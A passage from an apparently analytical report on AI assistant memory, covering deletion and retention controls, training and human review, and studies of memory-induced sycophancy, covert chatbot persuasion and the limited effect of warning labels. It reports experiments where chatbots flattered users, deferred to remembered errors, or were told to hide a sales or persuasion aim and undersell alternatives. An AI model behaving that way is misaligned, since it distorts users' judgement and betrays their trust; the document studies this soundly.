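An editable list and a summary give a user different kinds of control. When she deletes a note from a list, she removes the material the assistant retrieves. If she edits a summary of a synthesised profile, she has to trust the company to update the profile too. A conclusion in the profile may also have no single source. If ChatGPT had inferred from forty chats that she avoids pressure, deleting any one of them would probably not remove the inference.

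But a list can reflect a user's deletions less reliably than a synthesis. When Claude still used a synthesis, deleting a chat removed its contents from the synthesis within 24 hours. Under the topic system that replaced it, memory entries remain after the user deletes the chat they came from. Users who learned to clear Claude's memory by deleting chats can no longer rely on that method.

### Deleting

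To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, the woman has to delete it from her saved memories and the summary, delete every file and every regular or archived chat that mentions it, and disconnect any app, such as Gmail, where ChatGPT could find it again. Several of the commands sound alike but do different things.

| What the user does in ChatGPT | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less | The chat, file or email it came from |
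| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that note | The chat, and possibly a log of the note for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves her account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days | Separate saved memories and files |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
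| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |

The first command is the easiest to misread. It only partly limits how the assistant uses the information and does not delete it, but a person who never hears about her panic attacks again could reasonably believe the record of them is gone.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions to the 30-day limit for chats. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the limit doesn't apply to a chat it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

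In March 2026, Google told Gemini users who had connected other Google apps that to stop Gemini from using a piece of information, they had to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app that holds it. If they did only one, Gemini could find the information again in the remaining chats or the connected app. Even after someone deletes an email, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

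Each rule makes sense to an engineer, but a user can't follow any of them without knowing where the copies are. *What should AI forget?* includes a small test of what people do instead. The researchers gave 15 people a prototype assistant with ordinary memory settings and a message to send it, based on something each had once wanted an AI to forget. They then asked participants to assume they didn't want the assistant to keep the information. Only three found the memory settings. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation.

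The prototype was new to the participants, and people may do better with an app they use every day. But all 15 used AI at least weekly, and the researchers had just reminded them of a case they cared about. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. When the assistant replied that it didn't remember, the participant said, "I don't believe it." The number was still visible further up the chat.

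### Switching memory off, for good or for one chat

Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's off switch differ in how they treat chats that take place while memory is off, though the two controls sound equivalent. Claude never adds conversations from a pause to its memory, even after the user resumes it. When a user turns ChatGPT's memory back on, it may build new memories from any chat still in the history, which could include everything the user typed while memory was off.

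OpenAI may also make limited use of past context in rare, high-risk situations, whatever the memory setting. That is defensible if it helps ChatGPT respond safely to someone in danger, but it means that when users turn memory off, OpenAI promises only not to use past context for personalisation.

A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of memory from the start. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users must choose before the first message whether the chat is "Personalized" or "Unpersonalized". A personalised chat can still use old memories. If the woman asked about the management job in one, the assistant's memory of her panic attacks could still shape its advice.

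Copies of these chats outlast the conversation. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. Anthropic includes incognito chats from workplace accounts in the data that an organisation's owners can export. An employee who uses one to ask about leaving her job keeps the question out of Claude's memory, but her employer may still see it.

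Temporary chats also require users to anticipate what they will disclose. The woman thought she was preparing a talk and had no particular reason to make the chat temporary until she had already mentioned the panic attacks.

For a single chat, Gemini users can turn off Personal Intelligence, Google's name for personalisation that draws on connected apps and past chats. Gemini then doesn't use the past in that chat, but Google still saves the chat and may use it to personalise other chats. A user who wants a fresh answer and no lasting record needs a temporary chat instead.

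For the career advice, the most useful control may be a button Google offered alongside this switch, which regenerates an answer without personalisation. The woman could use it to compare the advice she got with the advice a stranger would get. A single comparison proves little, because answers vary between attempts anyway, but if "consider a quieter post" changed to "apply for it", she would have good reason to ask why.

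### Tracing an answer and limiting topics

Unlike the settings page, ChatGPT's list of sources can help her even though she has forgotten the chat. If the chat about the talk appeared below the career advice, she could open it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant without searching for it. This is probably the best of the existing controls, because it shows her the stored item when it matters. But the list may be incomplete, so the remark could have influenced the advice even if the chat isn't listed.

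Limits on topics, such as Claude's default exclusion of health, apply before the assistant stores anything. Turning off the setting that lets Claude save sensitive topics also removes the sensitive items it has already saved. Few other settings work retroactively. Anthropic also refuses to store some information even on request, including immigration status, criminal history and government identity numbers.

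Users can also limit memory by project. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so if the woman had prepared her talk in one, Claude's memory wouldn't have carried the remark into a career chat outside it. OpenAI has a similar option called project-only memory. Separating memory by project fits Nissenbaum's contextual integrity better than an on-off switch does, because information stays in the setting where the user shared it. However, the woman has to sort her conversations into projects before she knows which ones need separating.

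OpenAI is stricter about memory with customers who have legal duties. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, it turns the newer memory off by default and tells organisations not to enter protected health information while using that feature, because the contract required by American health privacy law doesn't cover it. It warns ordinary users that the same information may appear in memory if they enter it.

### Training, reviewers and courts

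A user can manage all of these settings perfectly and still not control how the company uses the conversation for its own purposes. The law professor Théodore Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. He reports in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that all five now train on consumer chats by default.

Users can opt out of training on their chats, but at least two of the five providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override that choice for the whole conversation, without a warning. Under Google's terms, if a user has turned off "Keep Activity", the setting that lets Google train on her chats, and then sends feedback, Google collects up to 24 hours of her chats along with it and may keep them for up to three years.

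Google ties the choice about training to other choices. Its Keep Activity setting also controls whether chats stay in the user's history, and in March 2026 Google made turning it on a condition of using Personal Intelligence. A user who wanted that kind of personalisation therefore had to let Google train on her chats, even if she would have preferred to refuse. OpenAI has a separate switch for training, and turning it off neither deletes nor hides saved chats.

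The clearest limit on deletion is human review. Google has reviewers read a subset of chats to improve its services, after disconnecting those chats from users' accounts. This protects a user's identity, but because the reviewed copies are no longer linked to her, Google doesn't delete them when she deletes her history, and keeps them for up to three years. A chat about a ten-minute talk at a particular conference might still identify its author, even without her name.

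Christakis found that all five providers can let people read consumer chats for safety, quality or support. One provider may keep flagged conversations for two years and the scores its safety software gave them for seven. Christakis is concerned that companies disclose too little, so users typically can't tell who may have access to their conversations, on what terms or for how long. He doesn't describe the review itself as abuse, and some of it protects users. Only Gemini displays a prominent warning in its app not to enter anything users wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

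Courts can override every user's settings at once. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and conversations that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and thought deleted chats might contain evidence of it. OpenAI objected to the order on privacy grounds, and the judge denied a user's request to intervene.

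OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although it kept some of the data from the preceding months for the case. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt throughout, so large organisations could rely on deletion more than individuals could.

OpenAI said that it held the preserved chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them. Users who had deleted a chat could therefore still keep it out of later answers, but they couldn't have it erased. No provider can promise to defy a court, and OpenAI's retention policy discloses an exception for legal obligations. Providers can limit what a court can order them to preserve by storing less in the first place.

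### Designs that act before storage

Several researchers have tried to let users decide earlier what an assistant stores. Dash and colleagues, who analysed the donated ChatGPT memories, built a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it predicts what ChatGPT might store from it, warns the user about anything sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", it suggests "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

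They report that over 94% of the rewrites prevented attribution to the user, based on about 36 messages. The researchers showed GPT-4o each original beside its rewrite and asked which attributed less to the user. GPT-4o chose the rewrite 94.4% of the time for one version of the tool and every time for another. Two of the researchers judged the answers to the rewrites and found 87% to 91% of them still useful.

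The rewrites sound less personal, but the researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT then saved less about users. Their records give some reason to doubt that it did. When one user asked what the philosopher Schopenhauer meant by a sentence, without mentioning themselves, ChatGPT recorded that the user was exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject. An impersonal question about panic attacks could produce a similar note.

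The tool might still have worked well for the woman. Asking "What can a speaker say if a panic attack starts during a talk?" would probably have got her much the same script. But she would have had to stop and approve the new wording, and do the same for every later sensitive message. Dash and colleagues didn't test the tool with ordinary users.

*What should AI forget?* starts with what people regret having told an assistant. The researchers collected 179 incidents from 146 people and sorted them into 15 categories of information that users wanted kept out of memory. These include health and finances, but also negative self-image, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and facts that could damage a career. Someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in technology, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed. Anthropic's published list of sensitive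 topics doesn't name most of these additional categories.

The researchers then built FENCE, a filter between conversations and memory. The user chooses which of 15 categories to protect, all of them on by default, and a language model checks each message against her choices. If a message matches, the whole conversation stays out of memory and, by default, disappears after 24 hours. FENCE would have protected the woman without her having to realise she needed it. But she might also have lost her script before the talk, unless she noticed the countdown and chose to keep the chat.

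The same 15 people tried both FENCE and the ordinary settings. Twelve found FENCE's memory behaviour easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. Their mental effort didn't fall significantly, apparently because choosing categories and handling exceptions replaced some of the cleaning up. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study can't show whether people would keep using such a filter or leave it on once it began hiding chats they wanted.

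FENCE's accuracy could become a problem in daily use. On 1,300 test messages, the small model it runs locally found about 82% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it gave were not among theirs. Larger models missed fewer labels but raised about as many false alarms. False alarms inconvenience the user, but misses are worse because someone who believes the filter is protecting her may say more than she otherwise would, as in the control paradox.

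Christakis proposes a separate channel for health and similar subjects, which he calls Sealed Mode. The provider wouldn't show advertisements in it or train on its conversations, and people could read those conversations only in exceptional cases. Any memory would be kept separate from the rest of the assistant. Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could remember a patient's history from one visit to the next. There may well be demand for it, since 45% of American adults in a survey he cites thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

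It is difficult to get the right conversations into the channel. Someone asking about chest pain would look for a health mode, but someone writing a talk wouldn't. Christakis argues that the technology exists, citing Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose servers are designed so that they can't keep a user's data after answering a request. That shows a company can process sensitive text without retaining it. Remembering it safely for years is harder, and Sealed Mode is still a proposal with no users to study.

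Memory Sandbox, a 2023 prototype by Huang, Gutierrez, Kamana and MacNeil, lets the user manage an assistant's memories during and after a conversation. It displays them as separate objects that she can edit, summarise, hide from the assistant or share between conversations. She can hide a memory without deleting it, which gives her unusually direct control over whether the assistant uses it. But she has to keep managing the memories, and we can't tell from a three-page demonstration how many people would still be doing that after a month.

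### Memory that the user holds

A more radical proposal is to take the memory away from the assistant's provider. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes a single store of personal information that the user controls and different assistants consult. The report came out of a workshop that HAI, the university's AI institute, organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business.

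An assistant would send a request to software that controls access to the store. The software would check what the user has allowed that assistant to see, select only the entries the task needs, remove unrelated details, and log the access. For a question about running watches, it might release the woman's budget and weekly mileage but not the entries about her panic attacks. The store would also separate what she had stated from what a model had inferred, and she could inspect and correct both.

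This would fix several of the gaps in today's controls. The user would have one main copy to correct and a record of who had read it. She would also be freer to leave an assistant, because she could switch to another without starting again. But the guard would still need to determine what information a task requires, and reasonable people would disagree about whether panic attacks are relevant to a career question.

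Earlier attempts at personal data stores attracted few users. Stanford HAI attributes this to the difficulty of running one's own storage, a shortage of compatible services, and the work of adding information by hand. It hopes that language models will remove much of this work, since people could set permissions in ordinary sentences. That is plausible, but the report describes no trial in which anyone did so. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that common standards don't exist yet, and that the companies best placed to build such stores gain most from keeping memory where it is.

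Memory is already portable to a limited extent. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other assistants, and Gemini accepts imports. However, Google treats imported memories like other Gemini activity and may train on them. Moving a memory also leaves the original in place, so the user has to manage memories at two companies until she deletes it.

Sharing a record would also copy its mistakes. The Stanford report illustrates its idea with the vaccination record of a boy called Ethan, which his parent shares with a new clinic. The sample record dates his last flu vaccination to October 2026, seven months after the report came out. The error is harmless in an invented example, but a real clinic would have imported it with the rest of the record. Even if the parent later withdrew the clinic's access to the store, the clinic would still have its copy.

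## Whether knowing about memory protects users from manipulation

A user who knows about a memory and leaves it in place still has one defence, which is to allow for it when she reads the assistant's advice, as a shopper allows for a salesman's commission. If people can do this, awareness protects even those who never open a settings page. If they can't, an old remark could change a user's choice even though she understands the system well.

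### When influence becomes manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. In a companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), they call manipulation "hidden influence" and distinguish it from persuasion, which offers a person reasons she can weigh, and from coercion, which removes her acceptable options.

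On this definition, awareness seems to be a complete remedy only if the person knows about the influence itself, because it is then no longer hidden. The woman would have to know that the assistant suggested the more expensive watch because of her panic attacks, not just that it has a memory.

Defining manipulation as necessarily hidden also seems too strict. Someone may play on a friend's guilt openly, and it can work even when the friend notices. It is safer to define manipulation as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Manipulation under this definition is usually concealed, but revealing it may not stop the exploitation.

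We need experiments to find out whether knowing about memory protects users from manipulation. On a related question, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks that a technology takes away people's autonomy has to show this empirically.

### Agreement that nobody ordered

Memory can unintentionally distort advice through sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students send their everyday queries to the study's chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each.

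The researchers then took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They gave five models each dispute, followed by some version of "Was I wrong?" The models saw the dispute alone, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile that the researchers had extracted from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

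Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, and a memory profile added 45 percentage points. A profile added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

The full conversations had much less effect than the profiles, adding 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A profile contains less information about the user than the conversations behind it, so that information can't fully explain the effect. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied each profile, contributed. If they are right, a provider could fix part of the problem by rewriting a few sentences.

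Suppose the woman decided after a bad week that she wasn't suited to managing people, and asked the assistant whether that was reasonable. If it behaved like Gemini 2.5 Pro in this study, having a profile of her would make it much more likely to agree with her. She might also take the answer more seriously because it seemed to come from something that knew her.

Three further studies from 2026 looked at memory more directly. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as relying on what a system remembers of the user's views when it should follow the evidence or the task. Ordinary sycophancy usually involves an opinion the user has just stated, whereas a remembered opinion may be months old and absent from the question, and it can affect one conversation after another.

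When Xiang and colleagues placed misleading memories before factual questions, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. In their example, a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space, and the system has stored a memory that her school taught her it was.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems that developers can add to a model. They generated conversations in which a user made a plausible mistake. They then asked the model a question on the same subject and measured how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

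When GPT-5.2 could read the whole earlier conversation, it switched its answer on 5.7% of the moral questions. When memory systems replaced the conversation, the rates were 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. The rise on science and medical questions was far smaller, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues drew their moral questions from a collection that excludes controversial norms, which makes the switches harder to excuse as deference to a user's moral convictions.

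They mainly blame the step in which the system extracts notes from a conversation. It tends to keep what the user believed and drop the assistant's correction. With one of the systems, Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistake.

When the simulated user backed down and accepted the correction, switching with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. This suggests that awareness helps, because a user who knows the assistant is wrong about her can say so, and the system will probably adjust. Asking the assistant to think again is no substitute, since performance generally got worse when Xiang and colleagues followed answers with "Are you sure?"

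*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by giving them short lists of memories, followed by questions that called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the user's remembered beliefs or identity in about 97% of cases. In a separate set of cases, the median model let irrelevant memories from one part of the user's life affect answers about a different part 53% of the time.

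Those percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get bad advice, because the researchers used a search procedure to find cases that make models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59% of the sycophancy cases and 4% of the others. But Bensal and colleagues found that the same model switched its answer on up to 41.2% of moral questions, so a better model doesn't remove the problem by itself.

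Remembering less isn't a simple fix either. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed the models only memories that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. But when the user needed the assistant to remember something, the failure rate rose from 20% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues similarly found that telling a model to be cautious with memory made it worse at personal recommendations.

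All these studies used older models and supplied the memories themselves or through third-party software, so they don't show how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini now makes these mistakes with its own memory. They measured the models' answers, not whether anyone believed them.

Advice that confirms what a user already thinks of herself can exploit a weakness in her judgement even when nobody is trying to steer her. Calling this manipulation may stretch the word, since nobody intends it. It is also hard to warn her about, because there is no plan to reveal.

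### Influence that somebody pays for

Memory could also help someone who intends to manipulate users. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, cite a review of more than 700 experiments on fitting a message to its audience. The average effect was modest but real, a correlation of about 0.20. They also cite a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents but lost much of that advantage without personal information about the people it was debating. An assistant with persistent memory already has such information about its regular users.

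Advertising has reached assistants too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites OpenAI's tests of ads in ChatGPT, an option its chief executive had once called a "last resort", and moves by Google and Meta to put sponsored content in their AI products.

These launches don't show that any of the three companies uses persistent memory to choose its ads. A provider can match an ad to the current question, as a search engine does, or to a profile built up over months. If the woman asks about running watches and sees an ad for one, her question is enough to explain it. But if the ad is for a watch that tracks stress, the provider could also have used its memory of her panic attacks.

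Whether the ad stays separate from the advice also matters, because people can learn to skip a box marked as an advertisement, but it is much harder to skip part of a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues studied an assistant that promotes products in its own answers. They wrote its sales instructions themselves, so their experiment isn't evidence that any provider does this.

### Warning people about a tendency

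The simplest protection is to tell people what kind of influence to expect. Carrella and colleagues tried this with political ads that suited people's personalities. They chose participants who were especially high or low in openness to experience and showed each of them 15 real Facebook ads without pictures or sponsors' names. Ten of the ads suited the participant's personality, and a pop-up warning covered five of those ten until the participant closed it. The final version of the warning said that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably through psychological microtargeting.

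Across three studies with 1,767 people in total, participants rated tailored ads about 0.15 to 0.2 points more persuasive than the others on a five-point scale. The warning lowered the ratings of tailored ads by 0.03 points in two studies, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.06 points in the third, which was barely significant.

Carrella and colleagues treat the warning's effect as practically zero because it fell within 0.126 points of zero. That margin is generous, since the whole advantage from tailoring was barely larger. Taken at face value, the warning removed about an eighth of the advantage in one study and more than a third in another. The warning didn't eliminate the advantage, as the paper's title says, but the results don't show that it had no effect.

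There are other reasons for caution. Participants rated how persuasive the ads were, but someone can recognise a clever ad without changing their vote. Some may have taken the pop-up as a sign that the ad was right for them. They also knew the ads were tailored using their answers to earlier surveys, which is less unsettling than learning that a company has inferred their personality from what they do online.

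*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot secretly instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Everyone outside a control group saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version only identified the chatbot as AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest version also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

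The banner about AI alone made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective, and made them less likely to say they would use it again. These effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). People still felt just as understood, validated and cared for.

The warning banners did not reliably change what participants thought about the conflict itself. Those who saw a banner were about as sure they were in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as those who did not.

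The title claims slightly more than these results support. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided that they would conclude a banner made no meaningful difference only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The table gives the largest improvement each interval allows.

| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair the conflict |
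|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| May agree when you are wrong | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus the harms | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Two of the six comparisons clearly meet the rule, and another is exactly at the threshold. Of the four that involve a warning about flattery, only one meets the rule. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect that the study couldn't confirm.

It is also hard to judge how much influence there was to remove, because everyone in the experiment talked to the same flattering chatbot, with no neutral one for comparison. However, earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

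Even so, the gap between trust and influence should worry anyone relying on awareness to protect users. A user who trusts the assistant less after reading the warning may reasonably think she has corrected for its flattery. If she hasn't, the warning has given her false confidence. Her lower trust might still protect her, because people who expect flattery may take fewer quarrels to the assistant.

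### Telling people what the system wants

A warning about a system's tendency doesn't tell users the system's goal. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers more than such a warning would. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it or swap it for a dollar. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored".

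When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%, yet only 22.3% of this group reported any bias.

Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but received a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The difference of 5.7 points wasn't statistically significant.

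That result doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The two groups were also in separate experiments a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable. But even a fall of 12 points would leave the chatbot far more persuasive than one that only listed the sponsored books first.

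The transcripts suggest that the labels did so little because a label on a sponsored book doesn't reveal that the chatbot is underselling the alternatives. The chatbot praised the sponsored books and tied them to the shopper's tastes, but it gave the other books short, flat descriptions or raised small doubts about whether she would like them. This underselling was more strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book than the praise was.

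Choosing a sponsored book wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average. After learning everything, people in the persuasion groups became only about five percentage points less likely to keep their book instead of taking the dollar. Most of those who had wanted the book still did. Someone who thinks awareness is enough could say that these people had heard a sales pitch, liked the product and lost nothing.

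Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a much stronger result with a much blunter disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on one of 60 issues where an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. The chatbot was told to rely on facts and evidence and to hide its aim of persuading them.

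Without any disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI, modelled on what EU law now requires, made no difference; people shown the label moved 13.1 points. This is unsurprising, because 98 to 99% of the group without a label said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing a label.

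A third group saw the same label plus an intent disclosure, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had been told not to admit its purpose. During the chat, a banner reminded them that the bot "is instructed to change your opinion". This group's opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as those of the other groups.

They also argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though not much more annoying. They judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. So disclosure may do some good beyond protecting the reader, by making people more willing to hold the company or campaign responsible.

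We can't tell which part of the disclosure worked. Learning that the AI had been told to hide its purpose may have mattered more than learning the purpose, since people dislike being tricked. Some participants may also have reported smaller changes because they didn't want to look gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the effect could fade once people have seen many such disclosures.

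Halving persuasion also doesn't necessarily improve judgement, since a person who resists a sound argument because of its source is no better off. If the assistant reminded the woman about her panic attacks because the speaking engagement really would be hard on her, automatically discounting the advice might hurt her. A good disclosure would help her tell useful advice from a sales pitch, but this experiment didn't test that.

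### Learning to recognise a tailored message

People may be better protected from manipulation if they know which of their characteristics a message targets. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, ran two experiments with 828 women in total. They showed each participant ten ads for beauty products, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which ones targeted her personality.

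In the first experiment, some women filled in a short questionnaire about extraversion, then spent at least a minute on a page explaining how they compared with other people. This group classified 90% of the ads correctly, against 64% for women who had filled in an unrelated questionnaire. In the second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without the personal result, but reading a description of extraversion didn't.

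The finding is encouraging for memory summaries. A page that shows a user how the assistant describes her could, like the questionnaire, make her think about what someone might appeal to. If the woman had recently read "worries about panic attacks" in a summary, she might have recognised that the pitch for a stress-tracking watch appealed to that worry.

But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured only whether participants could detect tailored ads, not whether they could resist them. Participants also knew that some of the ads targeted people like them, and their only task was to spot those ads, whereas a user shopping for a watch is thinking about other things. The description that didn't help participants is closer to what providers usually offer, a general explanation of how personalisation works.

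### Why the results differ

Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books and marked which ones, so their result counts against any simple rule that disclosing intent is enough to protect users.

The experiments disagree somewhat less when compared by the fraction of the measured influence that each disclosure removed. The fractions below are rough calculations from the published averages. For the books, the influence is the increase in the share of people who chose a sponsored book, compared with the chatbot that described every book neutrally.

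| What people learned | Influence without it | Influence with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ad suits your personality (Carrella and colleagues) | 0.15 to 0.21 points | 0.11 to 0.19 points | 12 to 37% |
| The chatbot promotes these books (Salvi and colleagues) | 34.4 percentage points | 28.7 percentage points | 17% |
| You are talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
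| The chatbot has orders to change your mind, and here they are (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |

The table omits Ibrahim and colleagues' study because it had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Warnings about tailoring and sponsorship may have helped a little or not at all, since the results are uncertain. Only full disclosure of intent clearly helped, and half of the influence remained even then.

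How specific the disclosure was explains part of the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which opinion the chatbot would push and how. The flattery banner described only something the chatbot "may" do. The pop-up on political ads described the style of a message whose purpose was already obvious. But the label on sponsored books was specific too, so specificity can't explain the whole difference.

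A more promising explanation is that people need their own knowledge or opinions to resist the influence. Someone with opinions about tax or immigration can think of counterarguments, and the warned participants did. But the book buyers depended on the chatbot for descriptions of books they may never have heard of, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up. They were in much the same position as the people who guessed the value of jars of coins with a biased adviser's help.

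People also need a reason to resist manipulation. A voter may resent a campaign that tries to trick her, but a reader who is happy with a sponsored novel has little to resent. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, and a banner about memory doesn't change that.

The stakes don't explain the pattern well. Disclosure worked much better for the policy questions than for the books, though the stakes were low in both. The stakes were highest in the study of real personal conflicts, where warnings achieved little. It is also unclear whether attitudes are easier to protect than choices, because how sure people were of being in the right is an attitude too, and the warnings barely changed it.

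These explanations are guesses, because the studies used different people, models, warnings and measures. A useful next experiment would repeat the bookshop study with a full disclosure of intent, telling shoppers that the chatbot was instructed to sell particular books and might play down the others. If sales of sponsored books fell by half, the wording of the earlier warning would have been the main problem, whereas if they hardly fell, shoppers' dependence on the chatbot for information would look more important.

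### What carries over to memory

None of these experiments on warnings varied memory. The chatbots had only what people told them in one conversation, and the tailored ads used a personality test. (A trial that did vary memory, over several sessions, is more relevant to dependence.) We therefore don't know whether a warning would work better or worse for an assistant that remembers a year of conversations with a user. The user might have learned to spot its habits, or might trust it too much to look for them.

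With that caution, providers' general notices about memory seem much like the AI label. An informed user who reads "This assistant remembers you" already knows that, and she still can't tell which memory affected the advice, in which direction, or for whose benefit. The notice gives a user who didn't know about memory a reason to look further, but it doesn't help her correct a particular answer either.

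The provider could say much more about the watch. If a manufacturer had paid for the recommendation, an honest provider would disclose the payment and the remark about panic attacks, and admit that the assistant had promoted this model over cheaper ones. Even then, the book experiment suggests she should also get a fair comparison. Gemini's button for regenerating an answer without personalisation could help, although leaving out her memories wouldn't necessarily remove the sponsor's influence.

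The career advice is a harder problem. If the assistant told her to avoid management because it remembered her self-doubt, nobody intended it, so there is no intent to disclose. The provider could name the memory it used, or warn that the assistant tends to agree with her. In the experiment on personal conflicts, warnings of the second kind lowered trust without reliably changing what people concluded. Changing how the assistant saves and uses such memories seems more promising, because it doesn't require her to notice the flattery and correct for it while deciding about a job.

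Those who defend memory on grounds of awareness can reply that adults live with influence all the time. Friends flatter each other and shops promote what they want to sell, and neither is always wrong. That is fair, and most of the book buyers stood by their choices. But this reply depends on whether the influence was acceptable, which is a separate question from whether the woman's awareness protected her. A provider that lets a sponsor use her panic attacks to sell her a watch would have trouble showing that the influence was acceptable.

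## Dependence and the freedom to withdraw

A user who can't correct for an assistant's influence can still switch memory off or leave. Much of the case for consent depends on this freedom. O'Neill could accept open-ended permission partly because people can withdraw it, and a default setting that nobody reads is easier to defend if anyone can undo it later.

But using an assistant may make it harder to stop. At first the woman wanted a script for a talk. After a year she might consult the assistant about every decision at work, feel uneasy when it is unavailable, and have hundreds of details stored in it that no rival assistant has. The off switch would still work, but she would lose more by using it and might no longer want to.

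Emotional dependence means needing the assistant for comfort or company and feeling distressed without it. Reliance on advice means turning to it for judgements a user once made alone or with other people. Lock-in means that she would face practical losses if she left. A user could be locked in to an assistant she dislikes, or emotionally dependent on one that remembers nothing about her.

### Trials that varied memory

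The most direct evidence comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no memory. For the second, it received a running summary of the person's earlier sessions, and for the third, a profile based on a long questionnaire.

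The table compares the memory group with the group whose chatbot remembered nothing. The differences are standardised, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

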